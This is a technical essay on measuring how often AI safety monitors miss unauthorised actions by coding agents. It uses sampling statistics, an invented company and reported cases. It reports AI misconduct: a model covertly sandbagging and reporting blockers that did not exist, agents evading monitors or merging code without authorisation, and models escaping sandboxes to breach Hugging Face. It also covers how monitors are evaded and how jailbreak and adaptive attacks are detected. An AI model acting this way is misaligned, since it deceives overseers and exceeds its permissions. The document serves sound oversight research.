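Suppose the company wants a stronger model to handle alerts with a low probability, so that its reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Before relying on the probabilities, it fits the prevalence correction on one month of alerts and checks it on the next two. Reviewers label every alert during those three months.

A sensible tolerance here is a factor of two, because a gap of one percentage point is trivial at 50% but enormous at 0.2%. A bin passes if the 95% confidence interval for the number of real cases lies between half and twice the predicted number. With invented but plausible figures, the test could look like this:

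| Corrected probability | Alerts in two months | Predicted real cases | Passes if reviewers find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 18,000 | 36 | 28 to 55 |
| 1% to 10% | 1,800 | 54 | 39 to 87 |
| Above 10% | 390 | 100 | 65 to 172 |

The ranges use the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. This makes them slightly too strict for the top bin. A perfectly calibrated monitor would pass all three bins about 90% of the time. With one month of alerts, it would fail the lowest bin alone about a third of the time.

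The 20,190 labels require no extra work, because reviewers already check every alert, but the labels have to be very accurate. If reviewers wrongly marked 0.2% of the harmless alerts in the lowest bin as real, the number of alerts counted as real in that bin would double. An expert should therefore recheck every alert marked real and a sample of the others.

The company should also check any group where it would respond differently to the same score, such as sessions that may expose a password. These groups are too small to split into bins, so the company compares only the total number of real cases predicted with the total found. A fair test needs about 36 predicted cases. The monitor catches about 9 or 10 password cases a month, so that check would take four months. The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the monitor or the monitored model.

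If the scores fail the calibration check, the company can still use the monitor at its fixed threshold, because the acceptance test didn't depend on calibration. But a pass applies only to the scores of alerts. About 5 of the 9,989,905 sessions below the threshold contain an unauthorised action, and a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly include none of them. The company can't check scores below the threshold with a sample of that size, so it shouldn't add them up to estimate how many actions the monitor misses.

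## Estimating the miss rate when failures are rare

The acceptance test measured the miss rate on sessions that the company mostly built itself. To learn the miss rate on live traffic, the company needs real unauthorised actions, including the ones its monitor passed. About 1 live session in 100,000 contains an unauthorised action, so reviewers would have to read about 5.9 million randomly chosen sessions to find 59, the fewest that can support a 5% limit on the miss rate. At five minutes a session, the company's six reviewers would need about 45 years.

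The company should first check that the problem is as rare as it thinks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe cases of monitor evasion in around 2% of them and of misrepresented success in another 2% or so. Some agents merged code into the main branch without authorisation. At a prevalence of 2%, reviewers would need to read about 2,950 sessions to find 59 events. These behaviours don't exactly match the company's definition, but if its figure of 100 a month counts only the incidents people noticed, it could be far too low.

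If the events are rare, the company can still learn something with fewer labels, but every way of doing so depends on an assumption about cases nobody has seen.

### Auditing the sessions the monitor passed

Reviewers already check every alert, and in an average month they confirm 95 unauthorised actions. The unknown number is *M*, the misses among the 9,989,905 sessions without an alert. Suppose the company audits a random fraction *f* of those sessions. Each miss has a chance of 1 − *f* of staying out of the audit, so:

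probability that the audit finds none of the *M* misses = (1 − *f*)ᴹ

If the audit finds nothing, the company can rule out, with 95% confidence, every *M* that makes this probability 5% or less. With *f* = 5%, the probability is 5.1% for 58 misses and 4.8% for 59, so up to 58 misses may remain. With 95 confirmed catches, the company can therefore conclude only that recall is at least 95 ÷ (95 + 58), or about 62%. Reviewers would have spent about 41,600 hours on half a million sessions.

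To rule out 6 or more misses, the company would have to audit about 39% of the unflagged sessions, or 3.9 million. Even then, a monitor with exactly 5 misses would usually fail, because the audit would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of them. Each miss found raises the upper bound on the total number of misses. At *f* = 5%, if the audit found one miss, there could be up to 92 in total, and recall could be as low as 51%.

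The company could spread the work over a year. If it audited 5% every month and found no misses, at most 58 would remain for the whole year, or just under 5 a month. It would still have to read about 6 million sessions, and it could add the months together only if the monitor, the agent and the traffic stayed much the same.

Lawyers have the same problem when they use software to find the relevant documents they must hand over in a lawsuit. In an elusion test, they review a random sample of the documents the software discarded to estimate elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Low elusion is reassuring only if relevant documents were fairly common to begin with. At the company, 5 misses would mean 0.00005% elusion and 95% recall, while 95 misses would still mean only 0.00095% elusion but 50% recall.

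These figures assume that auditors recognise every unauthorised action they read. If they overlook 20% of these actions, a 5% audit finds only as many as a perfect 4% audit. Up to 73 misses may then remain, and the recall the company can claim falls to about 57%.

### Sampling where misses are likely

A uniform audit spends almost all its time on sessions that are very unlikely to contain a problem. In stratified sampling, the company divides the unflagged sessions into groups by score and reviews a larger share of the high-scoring ones. If group *h* contains *Nₕ* sessions, and reviewers read *nₕ* of them and find *kₕ* misses, then:

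estimated misses = Σ *Nₕ* × (*kₕ* ÷ *nₕ*)

Suppose the company can afford 40,000 reviews:

| Monitor's score | Sessions | Reviewed | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Lower | 40,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest | 9,939,905 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9,989,905 | 40,000 | 4 | 5 |

The monitor caught an estimated 95 of 100 failures, exactly the recall the company requires. A uniform audit of 40,000 sessions would have had a 98% chance of finding none of the 5 misses.

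Importance sampling is the more general method. The company gives each session its own chance of review, *πᵢ*, and counts every miss it finds as 1 ÷ *πᵢ* misses. In the table, a miss counts as 1 in the top group, 2 in the middle group and about 994 in the lowest. The estimate is right on average over repeated samples, as long as every session has some chance of review.

The lowest group is the problem, because it could still contain up to about 2,980 misses even if a sample of 10,000 of its sessions contained none. If the group contained 5 misses, the sample would have about a 0.5% chance of including any of them. The company would therefore nearly always report about 5 misses when the true total was 10, and on rare occasions it would report about 1,000.

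Misses with very low scores are quite likely. For example, a monitor that drops the start of long sessions would score a session with an early deletion the same as a harmless one. Sampling by score is a good way to find misses for the engineers to study, but it can't put a useful upper limit on the total number of misses unless the company has some other reason to think the lowest-scoring group contains few or none.

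One such reason is evidence that doesn't come from the monitor. The company defined an unauthorised action as one that changes, deletes or sends data. If complete system logs showed that 90% of unflagged sessions did none of these things, those sessions could not contain a miss. The company could then sample from the remaining million or so, and would need to audit 390,000 sessions instead of 3.9 million to rule out 6 or more misses. That is still far more than six reviewers could audit, but the tenfold reduction is useful, and the company can test the assumption behind it by checking the logs.

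### Planted cases and replays

To avoid waiting for real events, the company can feed recorded problem sessions into the live system without telling the reviewers, then count how many the monitor pauses and the reviewers recognise. Unlike the acceptance test, this tests the whole process, including the effects of missing logs, late alerts and tired reviewers. The company can also measure the auditors' miss rate by adding some of the sessions to the audit queue.

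The company can apply the binomial test to the results, but it has to assume that real unauthorised actions are no harder to catch than planted ones. As with elicited test cases, people can plant only failures they have thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model produced novel failures that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. A live agent asked to produce a planted session may also recognise the test, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses as evaluation awareness.

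In a replay, the company runs the record of a past incident through its current monitor. The incident is real, but engineers have usually studied it and changed the monitor because of it, so it is closer to training data than to a fair test. A failed replay shows that the repair didn't work, but a successful one adds little to the estimate of recall. Even if the incident were new to the monitor, catching one case out of one would rule out only miss rates above 95%.

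### Comparing two monitors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The company can do the same with two monitors. If the first catches *n*₁ real cases, the second catches *n*₂, and both catch *m* of the same ones, then:

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Suppose the company's monitor catches 95 unauthorised actions, a second monitor catches 80, and 76 actions are caught by both. The estimated total is 95 × 80 ÷ 76, or 100. The first monitor caught 76 of the 80 actions the second caught, so its estimated recall is 95%. With only 80 actions to judge from, its miss rate could be as high as about 11%. If the second monitor has the same false-alarm rate as the first, it could add as many as about 10,000 alerts for the reviewers to check.

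This capture–recapture estimate assumes that the two monitors miss cases independently. Suppose there are 120 unauthorised actions, including 21 of a kind that neither monitor can recognise. The counts are still 95, 80 and 76, so the estimate is still 100, but the first monitor's true recall is 79% (95 of 120).

Shared blind spots always make the estimated total too small and the estimated recall too high. The method is therefore more reliable for rejecting a monitor than for accepting one. If the first monitor had caught only 60 of the second one's 80 cases, its estimated recall would be 75%, and its true recall would be even lower if the two shared blind spots. Adding a third monitor lets statisticians estimate how much pairs of monitors overlap, but they must still assume something about the cases that all three miss.

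The best second detector uses different evidence from the first. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from how users respond. A user who complains about a missing branch has seen the result of the agent's action, so the complaint can reveal the failure even if the session record looked harmless. But users also miss some failures, and may never complain about an agent that quietly copies a password.

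### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) tackled the related problem of predicting misbehaviour across many more queries than a developer can test. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour. The highest probability in a set of queries rose predictably as the set grew, and they used this pattern to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries.

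One forecasting method transforms each probability *p* into −ln(−ln *p*) and fits a straight line to the extreme values. On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. If the highest probability is 10⁻⁹ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, that factor is two-thirds, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is 10⁻⁴.

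The hypothetical company could estimate its misses by extrapolating from the cases its monitor caught by the smallest margins. Suppose it groups a month's confirmed cases by how far their log-odds were above the threshold, and finds 8 cases between 2 and 3 units above, 4 between 1 and 2, and 2 between 0 and 1. The count halves with each band closer to the threshold. If it keeps halving below the threshold, the next bands will contain 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2 misses.

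This estimate needs no new labels, because reviewers have already labelled the alerts. But it is fragile, because the band just above the threshold contains only 2 cases, and that count could easily have been 0 or 5 by chance. More seriously, the calculation assumes that misses come from the same smooth tail as catches. If the monitor never processed the relevant part of 20 other sessions, those sessions would score far below the threshold and none of the three bands would change. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues depend on a similar assumption, that later queries resemble the ones they tested.

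### OpenAI's evidence about its own monitors

OpenAI uses several of these methods on its own agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) describes a monitor built with GPT-5.4 Thinking that read internal coding sessions after they ended. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate internal attacks, and no real session raised an alert at the highest level. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure false negatives on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests.

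The number of alerts does not help estimate the miss rate, because it would be the same whether the monitor had missed ten serious cases or ten thousand. If there are no alerts at the highest level, that is equally consistent with there being no cases at that level and with the monitor having missed them all.

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is a form of capture–recapture, with employees as the second detector, and gives an estimated recall of 100%. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports, since ten independent reports would rule out only miss rates above 26%. Employees are also more likely to report conspicuous behaviour, which a monitor is more likely to catch. The monitor had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real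 use in several respects.

A later case had the opposite result. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI says its researchers noticed that on safety tasks, GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported blockers that didn't exist. The monitors did not flag this behaviour as misalignment in most of these sessions. These are real misses and good evidence of low recall for this kind of behaviour, but they don't give a miss rate for other kinds.

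By October, OpenAI had built a larger system, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Activation probes screen most of the activity, and a language model reviews whatever they flag, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the agent's record with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing used for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the activity it covered.

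The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language report, the company does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment. The sample is in effect an elusion test of the probes, so up to 58 misses could remain even if the reviewer found none in the sample. The test is much more informative when misses are common. If the probes had missed 1,000 cases, the sample would contain about 50 of them.

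However, the sample measures the probes only against the reviewer, so it doesn't include cases that both would miss. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. That eliminates misses by the probes for this work, but the reviewer's miss rate is still unknown, and a sample of what the probes clear can't help estimate it.

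OpenAI also replayed an incident from July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the strengthened monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the models first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face.

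This result is evidence about speed as well as detection, and 30 hours is a wide margin. For recall, it is a single case that OpenAI already knew about when it strengthened the system. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation. During the real incident, the monitors were not running on the evaluations where it began, so their recall there was zero. In a separate review, outside evaluators found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor might have gone unchecked between May and July. With that gap, even a perfect monitor would catch only about 90% of cases, if the unchecked traffic were no riskier than the rest.

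The September detection is better evidence in one way, because it happened live. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, the requests computers send to look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The case shows that detection and escalation to a person can work on a real escape. But it is only one detection, and nobody knows how many similar escapes went unnoticed.

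OpenAI has also tested its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two other models in the same family, although OpenAI acknowledges that it tuned the prompt for Sol. Diario TI reports that OpenAI did not publish the detection rates. The comparison can help OpenAI choose between monitors, but without the rates it doesn't show how much the best one misses.

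Any miss rate measured on earlier models may also be out of date. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a warning that if future models become harder to monitor to the same degree as Astra, confidence in detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour would soon fall significantly.

### How low a rate testing can demonstrate

Engineers reached a similar limit with aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered requirements of around one failure in a billion hours. Testing a single system for that long would take about 114,000 years.

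Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor knows little beforehand and sees no failures in *t* hours, the chance of no failures in the next *s* hours is about:

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand failure-free hours is therefore only about a half. A thousand hours of observation cannot justify strong confidence that the system will run for a billion hours without failing.

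The company's own limit is less extreme, at five unstopped actions in 10 million sessions, or one in 2 million. About 6 million correctly labelled sessions without a miss would support it. The company handles that many sessions in less than three weeks, but it lacks labels for them. Aircraft engineers had the opposite problem, because a crash is easy to recognise but no test can run for long enough.

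For the worst harms, the company also has the engineers' problem. Suppose it could tolerate one unstopped deletion of a customer's entire database every ten years. At the current volume, it would need about 30 years without such an event to support the claim that the rate is no higher than that, and it would replace the agent and the monitor many times before then.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence, such as the quality of the development process or the record of similar systems, could make up such a large difference. Conservative Bayesian inference uses prior evidence more carefully, but in the earlier example it only reduced the number of sessions from 59 to 38, which is far too little to justify a claim a thousand times stronger than the test data can support.

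Another reply is to combine several systems so that all of them must fail before harm occurs. Butler and Finelli objected that multiplying the systems' failure rates requires the failures to be independent, which is itself infeasible to demonstrate at such low rates. Knight and Leveson had already tested this assumption in 1986 with 27 separately written versions of one program, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict.

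Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way round part of this objection in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. They pair a complex system with one simple enough that it may have no faults at all. For the company, the simple system could be a rule on the database server that refuses every bulk deletion unless a person has signed it. Then:

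chance that both fail ≤ monitor's miss rate × probability that the rule has any fault

If the monitor's miss rate is 5% and the company is 99% sure that the rule has no faults, the chance that an attempted deletion gets past both the monitor and the rule is at most 0.05%. The company can multiply 5% by 1% because the rule either has a fault or doesn't before any session starts, so a session that is hard for the monitor doesn't make a fault in the rule more likely. The company still has to justify the 99%, which it might do with a mathematical proof or an exhaustive check of a few lines of code. It couldn't make the same argument for a second learned monitor, because nobody can plausibly claim that a learned monitor never makes a mistake.

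## Testing the monitor under changed conditions before deployment

In the database tool example, the company's monitor passed its acceptance test but missed 11.6% of live unauthorised actions. Somebody could have foreseen that users would connect the agent to a database. Before launch, the company can list changes like this, build problem sessions for each one, and run the frozen monitor on them at the threshold it will use live.

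### A table of foreseeable changes

Each row of the company's table changes one thing from the original test. The results below are invented. Each live unauthorised action belongs to the row that fits it best. Under the binomial rule, the monitor can miss at most 4 of the 181 problem sessions in each row.

| Condition | Share of live unauthorised actions | Misses in 181 sessions | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
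| Original test conditions | 60% | 2 (1.1%) | Yes |
| Length: over 200,000 tokens | 10% | 14 (7.7%) | No |
| Turns: more than 30 user messages | 5% | 3 (1.7%) | Yes |
| Language: Japanese | 5% | 3 (1.7%) | Yes |
| Topic: data analysis | 5% | 1 (0.6%) | Yes |
| Tools: a database client | 5% | 4 (2.2%) | Yes |
| Held-out harm: leaked passwords | 10% | 9 (5.0%) | No |
| Next version of the agent's model | None yet | 2 (1.1%) | Yes |

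The company can build several rows from the same 181 unrelated incidents, for example by translating the sessions or adding unrelated files to make them longer. The binomial test requires independent sessions within a row, but not between rows. Reusing incidents also makes a failure easier to explain. If the monitor catches a deleted branch in a short session and misses the same deletion in a longer one, length is the likely cause. Testing on leaked passwords requires new incidents, and testing on the next version of the agent's model requires sessions produced by that version.

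The threshold stays the same in every row. If the company wants a lower threshold for long sessions, that rule becomes part of the frozen configuration and needs its own test.

### Average, weighted average or worst cell

The company could judge this table by three criteria, and the monitor passes two of them. Across all rows, it misses 38 of 1,448 sessions, or 2.6%, with an upper bound of 3.4%, which passes. Weighting each row by its share of live unauthorised actions gives a miss rate of 2.2%, with an upper bound of about 3.1%, which also passes. A worst-cell criterion requires every row to pass, and the monitor fails it because of the rows for long sessions and leaked passwords.

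Testing the average miss rate across all eight rows takes the fewest labels. The company could spread 181 problem sessions over the rows, about 23 in each, and allow 4 misses in total. But a monitor that missed 20% of the long problem sessions and no others would pass about half the time.

The company needs no more sessions than that to estimate a weighted average if it samples the rows in proportion to their live shares. If it tests equal numbers in the seven rows that have live traffic, it needs about 490 sessions for the same precision, because one row carries 60% of the weight. It also has to know the live shares, which are hard to estimate from only about 100 events a month.

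The worst-cell criterion needs 1,448 problem sessions. Like the separate tests for ten kinds of unauthorised action, it gives a good monitor more chances to fail. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% in every row would pass all eight rows about 74% of the time if the results were independent. Raising this to about 96% would take 2,080 problem sessions, 260 per row, with up to 7 misses allowed in each row.

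The extra labels protect the company against changes in its traffic, because if the miss rate is below 5% in every row, it's below 5% for any mix of those rows. But a weighted average below 5% can rise above 5% when the mix changes. If long sessions grew from 10% of unauthorised actions to 60%, and the original conditions shrank to 10%, the weighted miss rate would rise from 2.2% to 5.6% even if the monitor stayed the same.

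A weighted average is usually enough for false alarms, because all the alerts go to the same six reviewers. The reviewers could handle a 1% false-alarm rate on long sessions if those sessions made up 2% of harmless traffic, since this would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. The company might still set a separate limit for long sessions to protect people who mostly work in them from frequent interruptions.

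A monitor that fails one row may still be acceptable under other conditions. The company could accept it for sessions under 200,000 tokens and send longer ones to another safeguard. It would have to enforce that limit in software, because sessions get longer as people work. Leaked passwords are harder to exclude because nobody knows in advance which sessions will contain one. The company would have to fix the monitor or prevent the leaks some other way.

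### How one figure hid a weak cell at Google DeepMind

Kramár and colleagues ran a test of this kind on probes meant to detect requests for cyberattack help in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts and some multi-turn conversations. They chose thresholds using a validation set that contained only short attacks and short harmless prompts. The test set had five cells of attacks and four of harmless prompts.

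Three of the attack cells had no counterpart in training or validation: attacks in very long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and adaptive red-teaming attacks, which another model had rewritten to disguise them. The researchers made the long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, by adding whole code repositories to short requests. The ordinary harmless prompts in the test set were all about coding, a subject absent from those in the validation set.

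The threshold rule minimises a weighted error on the validation set:

weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) ÷ Σ weights

False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50. False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks have a weight of 2, and misses have a weight of 5. The researchers chose these weights because attacks are rare and they wanted to block almost no ordinary users. They then used the same formula on the test cells to compare classifiers. These are some of the results:

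| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Adaptive red-teaming attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Maximum-based probe | 9.51% | 0.0% | 38.52% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
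| Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewer | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The mean-pooled linear probe fails on long prompts because it scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and every other token scores −1. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but almost exactly −1 in a prompt of 900,000. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can still together outweigh those on the harmful ones.

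Taking the highest score instead of an average avoids this dilution, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. The maximum-based probe in the table caught every long-context attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest result.

That solved most of the problem with length, but the selected probe still missed 42.46% of the adaptive red-teaming attacks. This is not apparent from its published weighted test error of 2.64%. The stated weights give an error of about 4.2% instead. A weight of 2 on each miss rate gives about 2.6% and also matches the published errors of the other four classifiers in the table, so the calculation probably used 2.

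With that weight, the adaptive cell counts for less than 2% of the total. If the probe had missed every attack in the cell, the weighted error would have risen only to about 3.65%. Raising the false alarm rate on long harmless prompts from 1.23% to 3.53% would have had the same effect. Similarly, the attention probe missed 88% of the long-context attacks, but its weighted error is less than a percentage point worse than the selected probe's.

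Other ways of averaging give very different figures for the selected probe. The simple average of its five miss rates is 16.5%. If every attack counts equally, the miss rate is about 4%, because known jailbreaks make up 83% of the attacks in the paper's samples and the probe missed only 2.4% of them. An acceptance criterion therefore has to specify how to combine the cells, or a developer could choose the most favorable average after seeing the results.

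The weights given to errors matter as well. In an earlier version of the study, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1. With that weight, the selected probe's design had a published test error of only 0.88%, but it missed 70% of the adaptive attacks and 39% of the multi-turn ones. Because these miss rates were so high, the researchers raised the weight to 5. In the final version, the miss rates were 42% and 26%.

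The researchers also used a worst-case rule when they had an automated system search for better probe designs. The system tried to reduce the largest of several weighted error rates, with a weight of 200 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 4 for misses. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore counted as much as a miss rate of 5%, and these happen to be the invented company's two limits. The worst-case rule is a better model for an acceptance criterion because a good result in one cell can't make up for a bad one in another.

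None of these classifiers would have met the company's standard. Even before conditions changed, every probe and reviewer in the main comparison missed at least 8% of short attacks, although the researchers suspect that labelling errors explain some of the misses. The 3.03% miss rate on long-context attacks isn't good enough either. It is consistent with 7 misses in 231 attacks, although the paper lists 1,718 in its sample counts. With 231 independent attacks, the binomial rule allows 5 misses, and 7 give an upper bound of 5.6%.

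Training directly on long prompts also reduced long-context misses, to 1.34% for an attention probe, but the training cost 22 times as much. Even after this training, the probe missed 35.5% of the adaptive attacks.

### Evidence that some probes transfer well

The results are more encouraging for probes that detect prompt injection. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes on eight open-weight models. Each probe had to detect any attack in the agent's latest tool result, whether or not the agent obeyed it.

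The researchers combined four sets of instructions to the agent, four groups of tasks and six attacks into 92 settings, and trained the probe on 8 of them. The hardest test used 16 other settings, in which none of the instructions, tasks or attacks had appeared in training. The AUROC on this test was between 0.934 and 0.979, depending on the model. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used results from the same test to choose which layer of each model to report.

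This design tests three changes together, so it is a useful addition to a table that changes one thing at a time. The probes also did well under other changes. A Qwen3-8B probe trained in English had an AUROC of 0.975 in English and 0.940 in Chinese. A Qwen3-8B probe also reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks. Under two kinds of adaptive attack, on two models, the lowest AUROC was 0.956.

These probes seem to detect something more general than a shortcut in the training data. However, Dong and colleagues report how well the probes ranked cases, not how many attacks they missed at a fixed threshold. A probe can rank cases well and still miss most attacks when the permitted false-alarm rate is low. If the scores of attacked and clean cases followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.975 would miss about 62% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and one with an AUROC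 of 0.940 would miss about 81%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the company would have to measure its own miss rate in each language at its own threshold.

### When the monitored model changes

A new version of the agent's model changes the activations that probes read. It also changes what the agent does and writes, which matters for every monitor.

A probe may not read the right layer of the new model. Dong and colleagues found the strongest signal at layer 2 of 32 in one model and layer 38 of 78 in another. They also tried feeding transcripts from other models into the small Qwen3-8B and applying its probe. This worked about as well as giving each model its own probe. A company that did this could update its agent without changing the activations that the probe reads for any given text.

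A new agent would produce different text, so replaying stored sessions is not enough to test an update. A reviewer that reads only text will give essentially the same verdicts on old sessions, whichever model the company uses next. Replaying the sessions through the new model can show whether a probe still works on the new model's activations, but not whether the monitor recognises that model's own mistakes. To test that, the company has to elicit new problem sessions from the new model, label them and run the monitor on them.

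OpenAI has a measure for how a change of model affects monitoring. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's behaviour. It depends on both models. A model that reasoned clearly in French would not be monitorable by a monitor that couldn't read French. Their measure is:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

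The true positive rate is one minus the miss rate, and the true negative rate is one minus the false-alarm rate. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Guan and colleagues chose g-mean² because models misbehave at different rates, which would distort a comparison based on accuracy or F1. A monitor that is right on 99% of problem cases and 99% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.99 if half of the cases are problems, but 0.66 if 1% are. Its g-mean² is 0.98 either way.

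The measure is good for comparing models, but it wouldn't work as the company's acceptance criterion. A monitor with a 5% miss rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate has a g-mean² of 0.949. If those two rates were swapped, the score would be the same, but the company would have about 500,000 false alarms a month.

The researchers test monitors on tasks where it is clear whether the monitor should have raised an alert. In one test, they give the agent an impossible coding task, so it must have cheated if its code passes the checks. They found that monitors generally did better when the agent wrote more reasoning, and much worse when they could see only the agent's actions. The company's table should therefore have a row for changes in how long the agent reasons, which are foreseeable too.

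These tests need enough bad behaviour to measure. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, a later post by Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes an apparent fall in monitorability during training that turned out to be noise. The test involved sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Late in training, most of the model's wrong answers were genuine mistakes, so the monitor had little sandbagging to detect. The researchers now use one set of samples to decide which questions count and another to calculate the score.

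OpenAI reports scores on some tests that contain as few as three problem cases. This may be enough to track a trend across many tests, but catching all three would rule out only miss rates above 63%.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. OpenAI measures this control by asking a model to follow a rule about how it reasons. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Higher control is a warning sign because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request is probably also bad at hiding things in it.

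The AI Security Institute found a similar change on its own test, where Astra followed the rule in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could also solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

OpenAI tested whether monitors could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in two models, Astra and Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of multiple-choice questions and avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. On a coding benchmark, the same kind of monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitor, which also reads the agent's actions, caught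 2.1% on the coding benchmark when Astra was trying to avoid detection and less than half when it wasn't.

Monitors performed much better in other tests. When Astra attacked a decoy system, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack if OpenAI had not told Astra about the monitor, but substantially fewer if it had. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack in all conditions. In another test, monitors detected every attempt by Astra to solve difficult maths problems in secret during a coding task.

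The decline therefore depends heavily on what the monitor reads and what it looks for. An attack on a server involves visible actions, but a deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also stresses that the evidence comes mostly from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

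That is a reasonable defence of the model, but it doesn't show that an acceptance result obtained on Sol still holds. A better-aligned agent may take fewer unauthorised actions while the monitor misses a larger share of them. If the number of unauthorised actions fell from 100 a month to 50 and the miss rate rose from 5% to 20%, the company would have 10 unstopped actions a month instead of 5. It has to measure both the number of actions and the miss rate again for the new model.

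An update can also remove information that the monitor needs. The AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's interface for outside developers did not consistently provide summaries of Astra's reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyberattacks. If the invented company's reviewer relied on these summaries, an acceptance test on complete records would not measure its performance on the incomplete records it would actually receive.

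The company should therefore treat an acceptance result as expired once the monitored model changes. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI will publish monitorability results for its future reasoning models for as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. If those results show a decline, the company can test more cases or delay an update. It would still need to run its own test if the results were good, because OpenAI's monitor, threshold and tasks are different.

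### What a passed table leaves untested

The company's table tests each change separately, but changes can occur together. A monitor that works on long sessions and on sessions in Japanese may still fail on long sessions in Japanese. The seven changes in the table form 21 pairs, and testing each pair on 181 problem sessions would take 3,801 sessions. Testing every combination, including the original conditions, would take 23,168. The company can test only a few combinations, so it should choose those it expects most often or that could do the most damage.

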